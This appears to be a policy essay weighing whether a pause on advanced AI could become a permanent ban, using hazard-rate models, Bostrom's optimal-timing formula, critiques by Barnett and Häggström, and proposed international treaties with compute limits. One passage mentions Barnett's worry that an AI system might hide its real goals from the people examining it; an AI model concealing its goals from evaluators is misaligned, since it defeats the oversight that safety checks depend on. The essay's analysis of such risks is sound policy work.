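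When progress does continue, the effect of speed depends on ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on any given stretch of progress. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel, as in Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds per pull. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can still make faster progress safer, but this is partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

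Both kinds of danger are presumably real, so choosing whether to build advanced AI means comparing their rates. Suppose building it carries a one-time 10 percent risk of extinction but, if it goes well, removes all other risks. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, people who refused to build it would face the same 10 percent cumulative risk after about 105 years. At the natural rate alone, that would take about 92,000 years. AI may also bring lasting dangers. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under transformative AI, faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction unless someone acts to reduce it.

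That study also finds that when extra consumption loses value quickly enough, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI would speed up growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if extra consumption loses value that quickly. The assumption that allows growth to lead to safety in their model is therefore also a reason, in the other study, not to risk extinction for faster growth from AI.

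The stagnation argument is also much weaker against a temporary halt. With the 65 percent simulation as a baseline, stopping all technological progress for ten years at today's assumed hazard would lower the chance of long-run survival by only about two-thirds of a percentage point. A halt that cut the risk from AI by more than about one point would make up for that loss. Barnett considers almost the same trade, a decade's delay for one percentage point less extinction risk, and rejects it because he thinks nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so 600 million would be a better upper limit. His objection is still serious, but it concerns people who would die during the delay and would apply even if humanity were certain to build advanced AI afterwards.

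## Whether a pause would delay advanced AI or end it

On the impersonal view, the loss from getting advanced AI late is very small compared with the loss from never getting it. In 2003 Bostrom compared delay with existential risk for a utilitarian who wants the future to contain as many worthwhile lives as possible. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion lives, yet he concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is one percent of a billion, so losing that much time is about as bad as a one percent chance of losing everything. In a 2013 paper he called a delay of several million years "brief".

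That figure covers only the lost time. Humanity could not safely wait ten million years, because at Rodriguez's natural rate of extinction it would have about one chance in 100,000 of surviving that long. The risk of extinction during the delay would reach that percentage point after roughly 8,700 years. Barnett has also objected that the calculation assumes our descendants would build an equally valuable civilization after the delay, although a million years of cultural and biological change might leave them with very different values. Neither problem matters much for a pause of a few decades. On the impersonal view, the lost time is then negligible, and the real risks are that a catastrophe happens during the pause or that the pause never ends.

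### When the delay itself is the loss

In 2002 Bostrom pointed out that many people alive today would like to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future has to include most people now living, he wrote, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be "a major existential risk", because nearly all of them would have died by then. He left open whether we should define a desirable future that way.

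Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a full analysis on the person-affecting view. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

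(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on what medicine could achieve, and would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which that risk falls, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

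t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the result is negative. Suppose each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait a little over nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, they should wait about eight months, and below about 19 percent they should launch at once. In a more elaborate version, researchers learn fastest once they have a working AGI to study. Bostrom then often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

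Like Barnett's objection to a ten-year delay, this argument doesn't depend on stagnation and would be just as strong if a permanent ban were impossible. At the model's death rate, only about 8 percent of people now alive would survive a century-long delay, and for everyone else the delay would be no different from a permanent ban. An opponent of slowing AI who appeals both to these deaths and to permanent stagnation is using two different standards. On the impersonal view, the deaths are a tiny loss compared with an entire future, while on the person-affecting view, a future that begins after we are all dead has no value. Someone could give weight to both views, but would have to say how much weight each one gets.

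Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he added in reply to readers that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls these disclaimers a way of avoiding responsibility. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The accusation seems partly fair. The subtitle of Bostrom's paper does restrict it to existing people, but he also compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition without stating that restriction.

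Häggström's better objection is that the model leaves out much of what existing people want. It counts the length and quality of their lives, but they may also care whether humanity continues after them. He expects most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. The surgery analogy hides this problem, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life. Bostrom also allows x to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would still pass his test if the survivors lived for 1,400 years.

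### How a pause could become permanent

Unlike the argument from deaths, the stagnation argument needs premise 3, that slowing AI raises the chance that nobody ever builds it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In most of them, somebody still develops advanced AI, perhaps in secret or for military purposes. Progress in hardware and algorithms might also continue during the pause and cause a dangerous jump when it ends. In the last of the fourteen, the one that matters for premise 3, a pause presented as a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever making it formally permanent.

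In a note, Bostrom suggests how a pause might be extended repeatedly. People often discount costs far more steeply over the next few minutes than over the distant future. A swimmer who has decided to go in may hesitate at the edge of cold water, and a government might likewise think "not today" each time the launch date arrived. Repeated extensions could also happen without any inconsistency if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Waiting a few decades may suit them, and by then a new group with the same interests may have replaced them.

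Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, though he worries more about it under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. His calculations give another reason to doubt it, since for many levels of risk they favour a delay of a few years at most, even for people of average age and health. Successive leaders would each want to wait decades only if they were unusually safe and comfortable, or thought the danger very high.

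The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who pauses. If the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, its pause ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He thinks a tightly enforced global prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

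In 2023 Barnett made a more detailed case that a pause might never end. He described three routes:

- Governments could ban advanced AI indefinitely from the start.
- They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a plan to close all the country's reactors.
- They could regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI in practice. Companies may legally build nuclear plants in the United States, yet nuclear capacity there has barely grown since 1990.

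Barnett's precedents include both short pauses and lasting restrictions. Scientists soon ended their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and Barnett says the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was also lifted quickly. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963, and many countries still forbid human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes.

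Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause on AI at between 10 and 50 percent. His definition covers legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market, so a ban that governments lifted after fifteen years could qualify. He discussed a truly permanent ban separately, which he thought a very stable world government might bring about over centuries, but he didn't consider it particularly plausible. His range also measures how likely such restrictions are overall, while Premise 3 requires an estimate of how much a pause would add to the chance of a permanent ban.

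Past moratoriums show that a ban can outlast its original purpose, but not that the whole world would go on giving up something as useful as advanced AI. The 1963 test-ban treaty has lasted for more than sixty years, but it left countries free to test nuclear weapons underground. Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power didn't stop other countries from building reactors. Countries that ban human cloning give up little profit or military advantage.

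### What would count as the end

Many of the people who want to stop AI have said how the halt should end. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that such a regime can't and shouldn't be permanent. They expect researchers to eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or some rogue group to get round the ban. They want to use the halt, which might last several decades, to make people far more intelligent through biotechnology, so that future researchers have a chance of building superintelligence safely at the first attempt. A world that carried out this plan would have moved some way towards posthumanity before it lifted the ban.

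Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the only choices are racing ahead and letting civilization "fade out on a single planet forever". But their proposed treaty has no end date, so somebody would have to decide when to end it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They suggest that the conditions for lifting it might include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might also require solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Each extra condition would make the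 world safer if governments met it, but would also give them another reason to keep waiting.

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text of a much shorter proposal from October 2025. Its signatories want no one to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban, not a temporary pause. The ban is temporary only if both conditions can be met, and the statement names nobody to judge whether they have been. Barnett doubts that researchers could prove an AI system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, if governments demanded proof, because the system might hide its real goals from its examiners.

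If an agreement has an expiry date, its restrictions lapse unless governments renew them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, the signatories would set up an organization to determine whether the conditions for relaxing the limits had been met. Any country could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events, mainly in case a country outside the agreement came close to building frontier AI. If unanimity seemed unlikely, approval by some of the signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. Governments could still renew such an agreement repeatedly, as Germany's example suggests, but one government could not hold up the others indefinitely.

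### Whether a ban could hold

Good exit conditions would matter less if no ban could last. When Bostrom doubted in 2002 that anyone could hold back a commercially valuable technology, he was thinking of a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and of technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. AI now has obvious commercial potential, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Rivalry between countries is also intense. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

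But AI doesn't fully fit Bostrom's description. The most capable systems need thousands of specialized chips made by a few manufacturers, so inspectors could find and monitor most of the equipment. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing hardware than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

That limit would soon be too loose if research continued, because the computation needed to train a system of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Otherwise, they say, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

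A ban strong enough to last creates the danger of permanent stagnation that opponents of a pause have in mind. In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom warned that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone continually, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would bring serious existential risks of its own, including permanent stagnation, unless it had adequate safeguards. A government with enough surveillance to find every illegal AI project could also find every dissident who wanted to lift the ban. Barnett similarly argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, since any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich.

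Scher and colleagues reply that their measures would be narrower than this. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so inspectors wouldn't need to watch everyone. They also think the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That is a good reason to worry about both courses, but it doesn't show that enforcement would remain narrow for decades. If forbidden research leaked and made training cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more people or let the ban fail.

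This choice weakens premise 3, because governments that didn't want a police state could end the pause. Opponents sometimes warn both that rivals would ignore a pause and that it would never end. Each warning could be right about a different kind of pause, but a pause that rivals ignore can't keep humanity from ever building AI. Only a ban with nearly complete enforcement could do that, and the enforcement would have to last as long as humanity survived. As with any political plateau, even a small yearly chance of collapse would eventually end the ban, though humanity might die out first.

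### How much risk of permanence is worth taking

An illustration with invented numbers shows how likely permanence would have to be before it outweighed the benefit of a pause. Let a be the risk that AI destroys our future if nobody pauses, b the risk if people pause first, and q the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Suppose a permanent ban is worth nothing, there is no background risk, and people are otherwise certain to build advanced AI. The chance of a good future is then 1 − a without a pause and (1 − q)(1 − b) with one. The pause improves the odds if

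q < (a − b) / (1 − b)

If it cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, it is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. If it cuts the risk only from 10 to 9 percent, the limit is about 1.1 percent. Changing the assumptions moves these limits a good deal:

| Assumptions | Risk falls from 20% to 10% | Risk falls from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent ban is worth nothing, no background risk | 11% | 1.1% |
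| As above, but a ten-year pause with 0.1% background risk a year | 10% | 0.1% |
| No background risk, but a permanent ban is worth half as much as a good future | 25% | 2.4% |

Background risk hardly affects the larger cut in AI risk but nearly cancels the smaller one, because ten years at 0.1 percent a year add almost one percentage point of risk. Giving value to a world without AI strengthens the case for a pause. If that world were worth at least 80 percent of a good future, the pause that cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent would be worthwhile even if it were certain to become permanent.

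Suppose, in the same calculation, that the decision to pause accounted for all of the 10 to 50 percent chance Barnett gives to an indefinite pause. At 10 percent, a pause that cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent would be worthwhile on the first set of assumptions even if every indefinite pause became permanent. At 50 percent, it would be a mistake only if more than about one in five indefinite pauses became permanent. That share seems far too high, given that a permanent pause would never end. If the pause cut the risk only from 10 to 9 percent, though, one in 45 would be enough at the top of Barnett's range. Someone who expects a pause to achieve little therefore has some reason to worry about permanence.

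A longer pause could change both the benefits and the risks. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, while a halt of several decades would give its enforcers more time to become entrenched. Bostrom's short pause after AGI arrives would avoid much of this tradeoff if researchers learned fastest at that stage. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, so developers who plan to stop at the last moment may stop too late.
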